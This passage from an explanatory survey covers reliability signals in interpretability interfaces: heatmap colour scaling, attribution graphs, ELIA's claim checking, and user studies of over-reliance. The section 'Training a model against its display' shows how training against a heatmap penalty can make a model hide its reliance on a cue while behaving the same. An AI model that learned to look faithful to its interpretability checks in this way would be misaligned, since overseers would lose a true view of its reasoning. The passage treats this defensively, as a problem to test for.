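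The leaf experiment suggests that a display can also help people who don't know what to look for, by directing them to the parts the classifier uses. This works only if the location is enough to suggest the rule. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the researchers on those experiments, proposes that heatmaps fail in more complex cases because they show which part of an image a model uses but not which feature of that part it responds to. If a heatmap marks a beagle's ear, the user still doesn't know whether the model responded to its length, colour or texture. Fel also proposes that heatmaps may fail because models use strategies too unlike human reasoning for people to follow.

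This is a reason for developers to look at many displays together before release. A clinician who sees highlighted bone in one radiograph might dismiss it as a quirk. A developer who compares the heatmaps for a hundred patients over 80 with those for a hundred younger patients is much more likely to notice that the model treats age as a sign of disease, and can fix the model before clinicians have to catch its errors.

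## Building reliability signals into the interface

Even faithful attributions can mislead when shown as a picture, and a warning beside the picture won't fully correct the false impression. Designers should therefore make sure the picture isn't misleading before they add reliability signals.

### All the facts and only the facts

*Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) describes a program that designs charts, so its criteria had to be exact enough for software to apply. A chart must encode all the facts in a given set and only those facts. A bar chart of cars and their countries of origin breaks the second condition. The bars for American cars are longer than the rest, and most people take a longer bar to mean more of something, although the data doesn't rank the countries. Mackinlay considered such implied facts dangerous because they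 may be incorrect.

Interpretability displays break both conditions. A simplified attribution graph omits the step in which attention picked out a word, so it doesn't show all the facts. Grad-CAM computes one value for each cell of a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and interfaces usually smooth the cells into contours. A contour that follows the puppy's ear suggests a precision of a few pixels that isn't in the data.

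Mackinlay treats how accurately people read a chart as a separate matter. He adopted a ranking by Cleveland and McGill, in which people judge quantities well from positions along an axis and worst from colour. A heatmap uses colour to show a quantity. It shows where the attribution is well enough, but two bars would better show how much more the ear contributed than the muzzle.

### Differences that a drawing hides or invents

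Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, offer tests that a designer can run by changing the data, or the way a computer stores it, and watching what happens to the picture. One equation covers them all:

*v* ∘ *r*₂ ∘ *α* = *ω* ∘ *v* ∘ *r*₁

Each side of the equation is read from right to left. On the left, someone changes the data (*α*), stores the result (*r*₂) and draws it (*v*). On the right, someone stores and draws the original data, then changes the picture (*ω*). So *ω* is the visible effect of *α*, and a drawing fails when *ω* doesn't match *α*.

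| Failure | What happens in the test | Example in an interpretability display |
|---|---|---|
| Confuser | The data changes but the picture doesn't | Two heatmaps of very different strength get the same colours |
| Hallucinator | The data stays the same, but storing it differently changes the picture | Equally strong features appear in file order, and readers take the top one for the main reason |
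| Jumbler | An important change in the data has no clear counterpart in the picture | Reversing the sign of every attribution changes the colours in no recognizable way |
| Misleader | A striking change in the picture comes from a trivial change in the data | One extra arrow makes the layout program rearrange the whole graph |

Many heatmaps have a large confuser, meaning a large change in the data that leaves the picture the same. Suppose the attributions for one photograph peak at 0.02 and those for another peak at 2.0, and the second map is exactly 100 times the first at every pixel. If the interface divides each map by its own maximum, it draws the same picture for both, although the highlighted region in the first photograph hardly affected the score. Kindlmann and Scheidegger discuss the same fault in a drawing of fluid flow, which shows the direction of the flow but not its speed.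 Varying the contrast with the speed fixes it.

For heatmaps, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one colour scale for a whole set of maps, with its top at the set's 99th percentile. Using the maximum would be riskier because outliers can stretch the scale, a problem that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes. If one pixel has an attribution of 50 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, the others share the bottom 2% of the scale and look alike. A small drawback of the percentile is that all pixels above it get the same colour, so the interface should mark them.

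A weak map looks almost blank on a shared scale, so users may think the tool is broken. Designers can offer a button that stretches the contrast, as long as the stretched map carries a label such as "×100". For class activation maps in networks like DenseNet, the interface should also note that a strong map isn't evidence beyond the model's confidence.

An interface that draws absolute values also hides the sign of an attribution. Adebayo and colleagues drew some maps with absolute values and others with different colours for positive and negative values. With a scale of opposite colours, reversing every sign swaps the colours, which is the kind of correspondence between data and image that Kindlmann and Scheidegger ask for.

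They also compare two ways of drawing a graph with arrows. When new arrows don't change the order of the nodes, a layout that treats arrows as springs still rearranges everything, but one that fixes each node's height by its place in the order stays the same. An attribution graph should set each node's height by its layer in the model. Otherwise, a small change to the pruning slider may rearrange the graph and lead a reader to believe they have found a different mechanism.

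### The unexplained remainder

The easiest reliability signal to add is the size of what the display leaves out. An interface that lists the five strongest channels can add a sixth bar showing the combined contribution of the rest. For example, if the five channels contribute 1.2 points of a class score and several hundred others contribute 1.8, a reader without the sixth bar would probably conclude that the five determined the answer.

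A bar showing the total contribution of the remaining channels takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already calculated every contribution. However, those channels could add 4 points and subtract 4, giving a total of zero even though they affect the result. The bar should therefore show the positive and negative sums separately.

For an attribution graph, the replacement and completeness scores serve as reliability signals, and the interface can update them as the reader prunes the graph. Neither score accounts for frozen attention, so the graph needs a written notice that attention is frozen.

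### Ranges and disagreement between methods

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggested that interfaces show how much each attribution depends on the path used to calculate it. For the detector that needs an ear and a muzzle together, an interface could show the ear's credit as "0.5 (0 to 1)", the value on a straight path followed by the range over all paths. The wide range would alert the reader that the two parts interact. The program would have to calculate the attribution along several paths, and using only a few may make the range too narrow.

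Running several attribution methods is easier. *XALIGN* (2026) shows attributions from three methods for a credit decision model, along with rules that describe the model. All three give the youngest applicants' age a positive contribution. For several middle and higher age groups, TreeSHAP and LIME give a negative contribution, while KernelSHAP gives one much closer to zero. *XALIGN* therefore treats those age groups as areas of uncertainty instead of choosing one answer.

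That is sensible as a display policy, but it's easy to misread. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that share four things:

- a value function, which defines what the output would be if only some inputs were known;
- a baseline;
- a path from the baseline to the input;
- a distribution from which the method draws its altered inputs.

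Interpretability methods that compute different quantities need not agree. In a comparison of six methods, the median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5. An interface that marked every such disagreement as "uncertain" would cover most of its displays with warnings, and users would soon ignore them. The interface should compare only methods that answer the same question, and display that question.

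### Baselines and counterexamples

An interface can help readers judge a display by showing a deliberately worthless one beside it. For a heatmap, this could be a small map made by the same method from a copy of the model with random weights. If the interface had done this for guided backpropagation, readers would have seen the outline of the bird in both maps and known that it came from the photograph. The extra map takes a little computation and screen space. A difference between the two maps doesn't prove that the method is good, because a noisy method also produces maps that differ.

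For a feature's label, the baseline is a deliberately weakened autoencoder's score on the same test. Counterexamples are probably even more useful than a baseline. The interface could print "active on about 1 in 12 legal texts" next to the label "legal language" and show three legal texts on which the feature stayed inactive. Someone has to find these texts, usually with the help of a language model, and the search will miss any kind of counterexample that nobody thought to look for.

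People who work with such scores want to see the evidence behind them. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. One considered understanding the score the most important issue. Another said he would trust a score that matched his own judgement, but trusting scores on that basis would keep him from using them to correct his own mistakes. The paper's interface evaluates explanations that models write for their answers to questions about images. Users can open a score to inspect the image, the explanation and the evidence used for scoring.

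### A control that runs the model again

An interface can also let the reader test the display with a button that covers a region or suppresses a feature and reruns the model, which produces evidence about the model itself. Each click requires at least one more run, which is quick for an image classifier but may be slow for a large language model.

Readers who can change a feature's activation with a button may push it far beyond its normal range, or test only the features they already believe matter. The interface can limit the range and automatically make the same change to a few random features for comparison. If suppressing "Texas" lowers the probability of "Austin" by 40 points and suppressing random features lowers it by 1, the reader has evidence that the "Texas" feature matters to that answer. If suppressing random features lowers it by 35, the 40-point drop mostly shows that the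 model is easy to disrupt.

Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations*, rerun a model with changed inputs and show the uncertainty of each prediction. Their model predicts how long steps in a factory will take. For a given case, they replace one input with each value seen in the data and plot the resulting predictions. They also repeat each prediction at least 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The colour of each point shows how much these repeats varied, in three bands that can be set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the variation on the training data.

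The colours can show when a replaced value leads to an uncertain prediction. They don't show whether an explanation is faithful, and a model that relies on a shortcut can still be perfectly stable. The bands are also relative, so a quarter of the training cases count as low in uncertainty however uncertain the predictions are overall, unless an expert sets the limits by hand. Mehdiyev and colleagues evaluated the interface by interviewing two experts, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

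### ELIA and its verified explanations

Many people struggle to read these displays, so some interfaces add a written explanation. A language model usually writes it, which creates a new source of error. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes an automatic check for such errors.

ELIA is a web application for studying OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It offers heatmaps over the words of a prompt, attribution graphs, and "function vectors", which place a prompt among known types of task. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each picture with a summary of the data and writes an explanation. The check then works as follows:

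1. Qwen rereads its explanation and lists the factual claims in it.
2. A program compares claims about numbers, words and features with the data from the analysis.
3. For more general claims, Qwen judges whether they are plausible given the data.
4. The interface shows the reader each claim's status, verified or contradicted, with the evidence.

| Analysis | Claims verified | Range across types of explanation |
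|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 181 of 204 (88.7%) | 86.8–91.8% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 (96.8%) | 91.7–100% |
| Attribution graphs | 297 of 308 (96.4%) | 96.0–97.8% |

Eidt and Feldhus call the scores for attribution graphs "uniformly perfect", but by their own count 11 of the 308 claims failed. The lower scores for heatmaps are more useful, because they suggest that about one claim in nine didn't match the data, and a reader without the check would have had no warning.

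A "verified" label can mean very little, though. For a prompt about the capital of France, Qwen generated the claim that the word "of" had considerable influence, connected "capital" to "France", and ensured that the model answered "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the word's average attribution, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that "of" had influence, but not that it connected the two words or ensured the answer. ELIA also verified a claim that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text. Its stated reason was that this is a well-established general principle, which would let the claim pass for almost any model and any prompt.

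Qwen also writes the labels for the features in the graph. When the program confirms that a feature about "country capitals" was active in layer 4, it has matched Qwen's explanation with Qwen's label, and the label may be wrong. Eidt and Feldhus acknowledge this risk of circularity. They compare directly where they can, constrain Qwen with fixed rules, and use settings that make its answers repeatable. The first two measures help, but repeatability doesn't, because Qwen could make the same mistake every time.

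The check's main limitation is that it doesn't test whether the analysis is right about OLMo-2. It only compares the text with the analysis, so a sentence that correctly describes a wrong arrow in the graph will pass. "Matches the analysis data" would be a more accurate label than "verified". Eidt and Feldhus tested the analysis against OLMo-2 separately, by removing the features and paths that their graphs identified. On a set of example prompts, this changed the output probability much more than removing random ones did. The graphs therefore identify parts that affect the output, but doing better than random removal is weak evidence that they explain the whole answer. The interface also shows readers the effects of removing individual paths, which is better evidence about OLMo-2 than a sentence's verification status.

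Eidt and Feldhus also ran a study with 18 computer science students, who rated the pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension, but no group worked without the explanations, so the questions may just have been easy. The study also didn't measure whether students relied less on an explanation that contained a claim ELIA had contradicted.

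### Records of checks and withheld displays

Many checks are too slow to run for each decision, so the interface has to show earlier results. A useful record of each check includes the model version, the method and its settings, the data, the date and the outcome, even when the check failed. For a heatmap, the settings should cover the four items that determine whether two methods are comparable.

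Readers may treat a record of checks as proof that the display can be trusted, and developers may list only the checks it passed. A fixed list that marks missing checks as "not run" makes such selective reporting harder. An average score over a thousand test images also doesn't show whether the map on the screen is unreliable.

The most drastic signal is to withhold a display that fails a reliability test. For example, if blurring the highlighted regions affects the score no more than blurring random ones, the interface could hide the heatmap and show the reason instead. This protects readers who would look at the picture and skip the warning. But a noisy test will reject some good maps and pass some bad ones. If a useless map has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 out of 1,000 will appear, and readers will trust them more because they passed. The developer should also count how often the interface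 withholds displays for different kinds of cases, since it might leave one group of patients or customers without explanations.

### A sample panel for one decision

For example, a moderator at an online marketplace might review a customer's photograph of a broken mug that a detector has flagged as AI-edited. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the panel | What the moderator sees |
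|---|---|
| **Decision:** result | AI-edited, score 0.81 |
| **Decision:** track record | Of 200 flags with similar scores, 148 were right (74%) |
| **Heatmap:** strength | Peak at 40% of the scale shared by all photographs |
| **Heatmap:** test on this photograph | Blurring the highlighted area lowers the score by 0.31; for 20 random areas of the same size, the average is 0.04 and the maximum 0.09 |
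| **Heatmap:** second fill | Filling the area with the average colour lowers the score by 0.27 |
| **Heatmap:** baseline | A small map from a copy of the detector with random weights |
| **Heatmap:** value for spotting wrong flags | None beyond the score, in a test on 500 flags |
| **Control** | Select an area, replace it and rerun the detector |
| **Record** | Detector version 3.2; tests from August 2026 on 1,200 marketplace photographs; not tested on screenshots |

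The panel separates two judgements. Its decision lines put the chance that the flag is right at about 74%, and its heatmap lines give good reason to believe that the detector reacted to the highlighted crack. A moderator who confused the two might take the large drop in the score as proof of forgery. The drop shows only that the crack mattered to the detector, and a real crack could have the same effect. The line about spotting wrong flags is meant to prevent this mistake.

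If the heatmap fails its test, the interface hides it but keeps the decision lines, because the detector's track record doesn't depend on the map. If the heatmap passes but the track record is poor, the moderator can still use the map to decide where to look, and perhaps ask the customer for another photograph of the crack, which should then settle the case.

Nine lines are too many for someone who handles hundreds of cases a day. By default, the panel could show the track record, the map and a one-sentence caption, such as "This map shows what the detector reacted to, not whether the photograph is fake." Users can click to see the rest, but failed or missing tests should always be visible.

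### One combined score

The case for replacing the whole panel with a single number is strong when the question is whether the decision is right. A busy person will probably read one number but may not read nine. Someone also has to weigh the evidence, and an evaluator with labelled cases may do that better than a moderator with ten seconds. The evaluator can fit a formula to past cases, as the radiograph researchers did with their margin and enrichment measures, and check how often decisions with a given score are correct.

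An interface should show the reliability of the decision separately from that of the display, because a combined score can hide which one is unreliable. Suppose the heatmap scores 0.95 for faithfulness and the decision has a 55% chance of being right. The average is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the heatmap scores 0.55 and the decision has a 95% chance of being right. The moderator should use the heatmap and doubt the flag in the first case, and do the reverse in the second. The average hides this difference, which Kindlmann and Scheidegger would call a confuser, a change in the data that doesn't change the display.

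Combining several measures of the display alone has a similar problem. ExCritique gives an explanation one score for the share of its visual claims that the image supports and another for the share of relevant things in the image that it mentions. These resemble Mackinlay's two conditions, only the facts and all the facts. An explanation that makes one true but trivial statement could score 1.0 and 0.2, which gives it the same average as an explanation that scores 0.6 on both. Hossain and colleagues show the scores separately so that users can investigate where the two differ.

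The choice of weights can also decide which method wins. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) compares methods that attribute a model's uncertainty, rather than its output, to the inputs. On a wine dataset, SHAP scored poorly on a test of whether perturbed inputs rise in the ranking, but best on a measure of stability. A developer can favour SHAP by giving stability more weight.

A number labelled "trust" would be even worse. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both actual and perceived trustworthiness, and that each has several elements. Users couldn't know which of these the number measures. If an interface needs a short verdict on the display, it can report the worst test result, such as "fails the deletion test", instead of an average. Users then know what is wrong, and good results on other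 tests can't offset it.

### When to measure the signals again

A new model version invalidates the display's test results, even if the new model gives the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared SHAP attributions from pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the attributions was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk. The first rating is attributed mainly to prior convictions and the second mainly to age, though each attribution can be right about its own model.

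A team that monitors only accuracy would not notice such a change. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, so routinely retraining the same kind of model may matter less, at least for tabular data. Thackshanaramana B also proposes a score that predicts whether an explanation will be stable across kinds of model. A low score is a warning against general claims about why defendants are high-risk, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is unfaithful to the model in use.

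The measurements must also be repeated for new data, because a signal that indicates the right decision at one hospital can indicate the wrong one at another. The faithfulness tests need only new inputs, but the decision's track record needs new inputs with known answers, which take longer to collect. Until these are available, the panel should show the track record as unknown. The software can enforce part of this by removing old results whenever the model file changes or incoming data falls outside the range the tests covered.

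### Training a model against its display

Training can also improve what the display shows without improving the model. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised the possibility of training models with feedback on how they reach decisions, so that they make the right decisions for the right reasons. Such training is technically easy because developers can calculate how to change the weights to alter the display.

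A small example shows how such training can produce the kind of misleading model that the article warned about. A developer sees that a dog classifier's heatmap highlights grass, and adds a penalty to the training:

loss = classification error + *λ* × (attribution to the grass)

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Let *b* be the amount of grass in the picture, from 0 to 1, and compare two ways in which grass could raise the "Labrador retriever" score:

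*h*₁(*b*) = *b* and *h*₂(*b*) = 2*b* − *b*²

Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ add 0 points without grass and 1 point with full grass (*b* = 1). The interface calculates attribution by multiplying the input by the slope. At *b* = 1, the slope of *h*₁ is 1, so the grass gets an attribution of 1. The slope of *h*₂ is 2 − 2 = 0, so the grass gets an attribution of 0. If every training photograph has either full grass or none, the two versions make the same predictions, and training can remove the grass from the heatmap by moving from *h*₁ to *h*₂ without making the model depend less on grass.

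Removing the grass would expose this, since the score would fall by 1 point. Integrated gradients would also expose it, because its credits add up to the change in the output. But if the developer then trained against integrated gradients, the model might learn to pick up the same cue from parts of the picture that the penalty doesn't cover.

The problem can arise without such a penalty. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the most sensible heatmaps is also selecting for appearance, though less strongly. The same is true of a team that rewards its engineers for a higher replacement score.

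Training a model on feedback about its reasons may still be worthwhile, but the display used for the training can no longer serve as evidence that the training worked. Checking that requires at least one intervention test that was not used to train or choose the model, run on cases that were not used for either purpose.

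## Testing whether people use the reliability signals well

The panel for the broken mug works only if moderators read each line and understand what it measures. A moderator might ignore a line, or take a good test result for the heatmap as a reason to believe the flag. Some signals will also be wrong, and a reader who follows a wrong signal may do worse than one who never saw it. Experiments with readers can measure these effects using the earlier acceptance rates for right outputs (*R*) and wrong ones (*W*).

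### Two scores for written explanations

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested reliability signals on people who couldn't check the answers themselves. Participants were given a vision-language model's answer to a question about an image, along with a written explanation, but never saw the image. Blind users of such a model are in the same position.

In one example, the model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. It answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun. The right answer is "afternoon", but someone who reads the explanation without seeing the photograph has little reason to doubt the model's answer. For this reason, He and colleagues calculate two scores from the explanation.

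Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that are really in the image. The language model GPT-4o turns the details into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and then answers them while looking at the image:

visual fidelity = (number of "yes" answers) / (number of questions)

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. Software first hides the answer words in the explanation. Another model then estimates the probability that the remaining text supports each option:

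contrastiveness = P(text supports the chosen answer) / (sum of these probabilities over all options)

The explanation for "noon" has a visual fidelity of 0.50. It supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, because it doesn't include the time on the clock. The probabilities for the other options are close to zero, so contrastiveness is 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which gives users good reason to be cautious.

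Neither score measures faithfulness, because a model could choose "noon" for an unrelated reason and then write an explanation in which every detail is correct. In this experiment, the model did choose its answer before writing the explanation. The scores are signals about the decision and should be judged by whether they help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### What the scores did to decisions

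The main test used 100 multiple-choice questions about photographs from the A-OKVQA dataset. The model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, had answered half of them incorrectly. Thirty participants used each version of the interface. Each participant judged 10 of the model's answers as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They gained 10 cents for a right judgement and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

In the table, *R* is worked out from the published rates, and "unsure" counts as not accepting. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses.

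| Shown with the explanation | *R* | *W* | *R* − *W*, in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 60.7% | 18.0 | 59.1% |
| Random score | 69.3% | 50.7% | 18.6 | 59.9% |
| Visual fidelity, as a number | 82.7% | 58.7% | 24.0 | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness, as a number | 84.7% | 56.7% | 28.0 | 64.1% |
| Both numbers | 81.3% | 48.7% | 32.6 | 66.4% |
| Product of the two | 81.3% | 45.3% | 36.0 | 70.2% |
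| Visual fidelity, in words | 80.0% | 45.3% | 34.7 | 68.6% |
| Contrastiveness, in words | 78.0% | 56.7% | 21.3 | 61.3% |
| Both, in words | 78.7% | 46.0% | 32.7 | 67.2% |

The product did best. It raised accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points without making people reject more right answers.

The random score, a meaningless number between 0 and 1, lowered over-reliance by 10 points, about two thirds as much as the product did. *R* fell by almost as much, so people had become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who measured only *W* would have called the random score a success. People also chose "unsure" more often, in 14.3% of cases instead of 8.7%.

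The product's lead is easy to overstate. With only 30 people per version, the smaller differences in the table may well be due to chance, and people still accepted 45% of the wrong answers when the product was on the screen.

In a follow-up, the same people judged each answer three times: alone, with its explanation, and with a score added. He and colleagues describe accuracy as rising across the three judgements, but for three of the numerical versions, adding the score barely changed it. The visual fidelity number, for instance, moved accuracy from 63.4% to 63.5%. People did become much less likely to answer "unsure", so they may have been deciding harder cases by then. The follow-up didn't include the product.

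Part of the benefit may also have come from a second opinion by a stronger model. GPT-4o, which checked the visual details, answered 91.0% of the full set of 500 questions correctly, compared with 69.6% for LLaVA, the model participants were judging. Someone with access to GPT-4o could ask it the question directly. He and colleagues found that smaller models can do the checking about as well, but they didn't test those versions with people.

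The most important missing comparison is with LLaVA's own confidence, which He and colleagues calculated but never showed to participants. On A-OKVQA, it was much closer to the true rate of correct answers than any of their scores. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many academic subjects, confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the product did somewhat better. The experiment therefore shows that a good number helps people who would otherwise have none, but leaves open whether LLaVA's confidence would have been enough.

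### Following the number, whatever its name

He and colleagues also showed people the same product values under three different labels: confidence that the explanation was correct, that it described the image accurately, or that it ruled out the other choices. Accuracy was 70.2%, 67.5% and 68.5% respectively, and *W* stayed between 44% and 46%. They conclude that people respond to the values and not to the label.

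That is roughly right for the product, but less so for contrastiveness. Accuracy with contrastiveness was 64.1% under its own description and 69.1% when it was described as general confidence, a gap as large as some of the benefits in the table. All three descriptions also began with "AI Confidence that the explanation", so anyone who skimmed them would have seen the same label each time. More distinct names might have had a larger effect.

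Still, this suggests a risk for interfaces that show one number for the display and another for the decision. If people treat any high percentage as a sign that the answer is right, a heatmap with a faithfulness score of 95% will make them more willing to accept a wrong flag. Naming the score carefully probably won't prevent this. An explicit caption like the one on the mug panel might, but that needs testing.

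It also means that errors in a score are likely to become errors in people's decisions. He and colleagues measured how far each score was from the truth with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of right answers at each level of score. They then showed four scores under the same description:

| Score | Calibration error | Readers' accuracy |
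|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.133 | 70.2% |
| Average of the two | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Visual fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |

The calibration error accounts for about 60% of the variation in accuracy, but with only four scores, a relation that strong could well be due to chance. Calibration also can't be the whole explanation. Half of the answers in this test were right, so a score of 50% on every answer would have had a calibration error of zero without helping anyone.

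A reliability signal can fail because its scores don't match how often answers are right, or because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that 60% of answers with a score of 0.9 are right, but only 30% of answers with a score of 0.7. The scores rank the answers well, but a reader who takes 0.7 to mean "probably right" will usually be wrong. The developer can fix this by showing the measured rates, 60% and 30%, instead of the raw scores. If right and wrong answers get the same scores, relabelling won't help, and the developer should remove the signal.

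Either fault can appear when the questions change. The calibration error of visual fidelity averaged 0.144 on A-OKVQA but 0.501 on MMMU-Pro, so an interface that had worked well on the first set would show badly misleading percentages on the second. Readers couldn't tell this from the percentages alone.

### Giving readers evidence to weigh

A signal in words gives people details they can examine. For visual fidelity, He and colleagues listed up to two details from the explanation that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it hadn't. This lowered *W* to 45.3%, compared with 58.7% for the number. On a second set of questions, which blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, accuracy was 69.1% with the words, 64.7% with the number and 59.4% with neither.

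Contrastiveness worked less well when the interface expressed it in words than when it showed a number. When the interface listed the other answers that the explanation also supported, people rejected 16.0% of the right answers, compared with 8.7% when they saw the number. This is probably because a list of alternatives raises doubt without indicating how much doubt is reasonable, while an unconfirmed detail shows the reader what is wrong with the explanation.

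Doctors have much more knowledge to bring to such evidence. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface for a model that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four types, one normal and three abnormal. For each beat, the interface shows the 50 training beats that the model represents most similarly. Users see how many belong to each type and can overlay their curves. If the curves agree and nearly all belong to one type, the model was trained on many beats like this one.

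Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students compared this with a feature-importance display, which gave the model's probability and highlighted the parts of the curve that had influenced it most. With each interface, they thought aloud while judging 12 beats, 4 of which the model had misclassified. In a third round, they could also edit the beat.

| Agreement with the model | Highlights and probability | Similar beats | Similar beats and editing |
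|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions (8 each) | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions (4 each) | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown the highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven leaned towards the right answer, saw the model's wrong one, and then found reasons for it in the curve. One first called a beat abnormal, then persuaded herself it was normal after reading the model's answer. When shown the similar beats, participants could see which types the model was uncertain between. One noticed that the "normal" beats among them had a small wave that the patient's beat lacked, and so rejected the model's answer of "normal" and chose the right type.

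These figures come from 14 people and 56 judgements of wrong predictions per interface. In many of those cases, participants asked for more information instead of rejecting the prediction, which may be the best response in a clinic. The two interfaces also chose the predicted type differently, one by the highest probability and the other by the majority of similar beats. A count such as "30 of 50" is also a form of confidence, and may be easier to understand than a probability. Testing a version with only the count would show how much the curves contributed.

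### Letting readers run a test

The editor in the electrocardiogram study let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a beat and see how the model's answer changed. This is close to the control in the mug panel. Ten of the 14 participants used the editor to test a specific idea about the model, and some said they understood the model better afterwards. But participants didn't agree with wrong predictions any less often, with the rate going from 48% to 50%. They always used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

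Users can correctly predict how a model will respond and still become more confident in its classification than the test justifies. In one study, the model had classified a heartbeat as "ventricular ectopic", an early beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. A participant thought the model had done so because the beat was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the answer to "normal". It did, and the participant became more confident in the classification. But such beats are typically broad, as another participant remarked. The test correctly showed what the model responded to, but the participant also took it as evidence that the diagnosis was right. That would require narrowness to be a valid medical sign of a ventricular ectopic beat.

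Tests also require more of users than the other signals do. The medical students often couldn't think of anything to test. Five participants made changes whose results they couldn't explain, usually because the model had seen too few examples of the rarer types. An interface can help by suggesting a few edits and explaining what each result would mean. Without such help, a number is easier to use, though users have to trust it without checking. They can check evidence and tests only if they have the knowledge and time.

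### Showing uncertainty or reducing it

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied uncertainty in the attributions a display shows. Participants played quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting wines. A model predicted each wine's score from five chemical measurements, and a bar chart showed how much of the score was attributed to each measurement. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain, so their attributions were too.

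One version of the interface printed this uncertainty next to each bar as a plus-or-minus figure. A second reduced the attributions of the uncertain measurements and shifted the difference to the other measurements. In one example, alcohol's contribution shrank from +2.5 to +1.3. A third version did both. The remaining two were a plain chart and no chart. Participants recruited online each used two of the five versions and judged 15 wines per version.

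Showing the uncertainty made people slower, and reducing it raised their ratings of trust and helpfulness. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that reducing the uncertainty also improved decisions, but their results table shows no significant difference between neighbouring versions in how many wines people judged correctly or how close their estimates came to the true score.

The experiment couldn't have revealed over-reliance, because anyone who copied the model would have made the correct decision to accept or reject every time. If some predictions had been wrong, the extra trust might have done harm. The reduced bars also came from a change to the explanation only, and the model still relied on the alcohol reading as before. Wang and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the new bars agree better with the model on average across the possible true values of the measurement.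 That is a reasonable aim, but users then need to know that the bars describe a range of possible wines rather than the one reading in front of them.

Interviews with 12 people recruited through a university mailing list suggest that an accurate plus-or-minus figure doesn't reliably improve judgement because people use it differently. One gave a higher estimate of the overall uncertainty after seeing it broken down by measurement, although the total hadn't changed. Another became more confident in rejecting a wine. A third thought vinegar taint should have counted in a wine's favour, but the model gave it −0.1. When she saw an uncertainty of 1.0, she raised her own estimate by 1.0 to fit that belief.

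### Studies that measured only trust ratings

Changing what people say about a model is easier than improving their decisions. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine choosing a model that reads handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map that combined a global explanation (the whole dataset, coloured by how uncertain the model was) with local ones (examples of digits the model had marked as certain or uncertain).

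People who saw the maps of two models with the same accuracy figures gave better ratings to the better-trained one, whose map showed less uncertainty (2.91 against 3.51 on a scale where 1 is best). They could therefore read the map, but the experiment can't distinguish good judgement from a preference for maps that show less uncertainty. A badly trained model can make wrong predictions with high confidence, so a pair in which the worse model's map showed less uncertainty would have been a harder test.

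The map did not significantly increase satisfaction or trust compared with the accuracy figures alone. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the map significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above their threshold of 0.05. Participants did not have to accept or reject the reading of a particular digit.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about a model's weaknesses lowers excessive trust. In the study, 418 adults in the UK each rated a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a heatmap, and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data. Beforehand, one group received only basic information. Three groups also saw example predictions: confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that slightly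 rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's answer.

Participants who knew about this weakness trusted the predictions more, by about 6 points out of 100, than those with only basic information. They may have taken the frankness as a sign of a careful developer, or the longer introduction may have made the system seem more familiar. The warning itself may not be the cause, because trust wasn't significantly different in the group that saw the same kinds of example without it.

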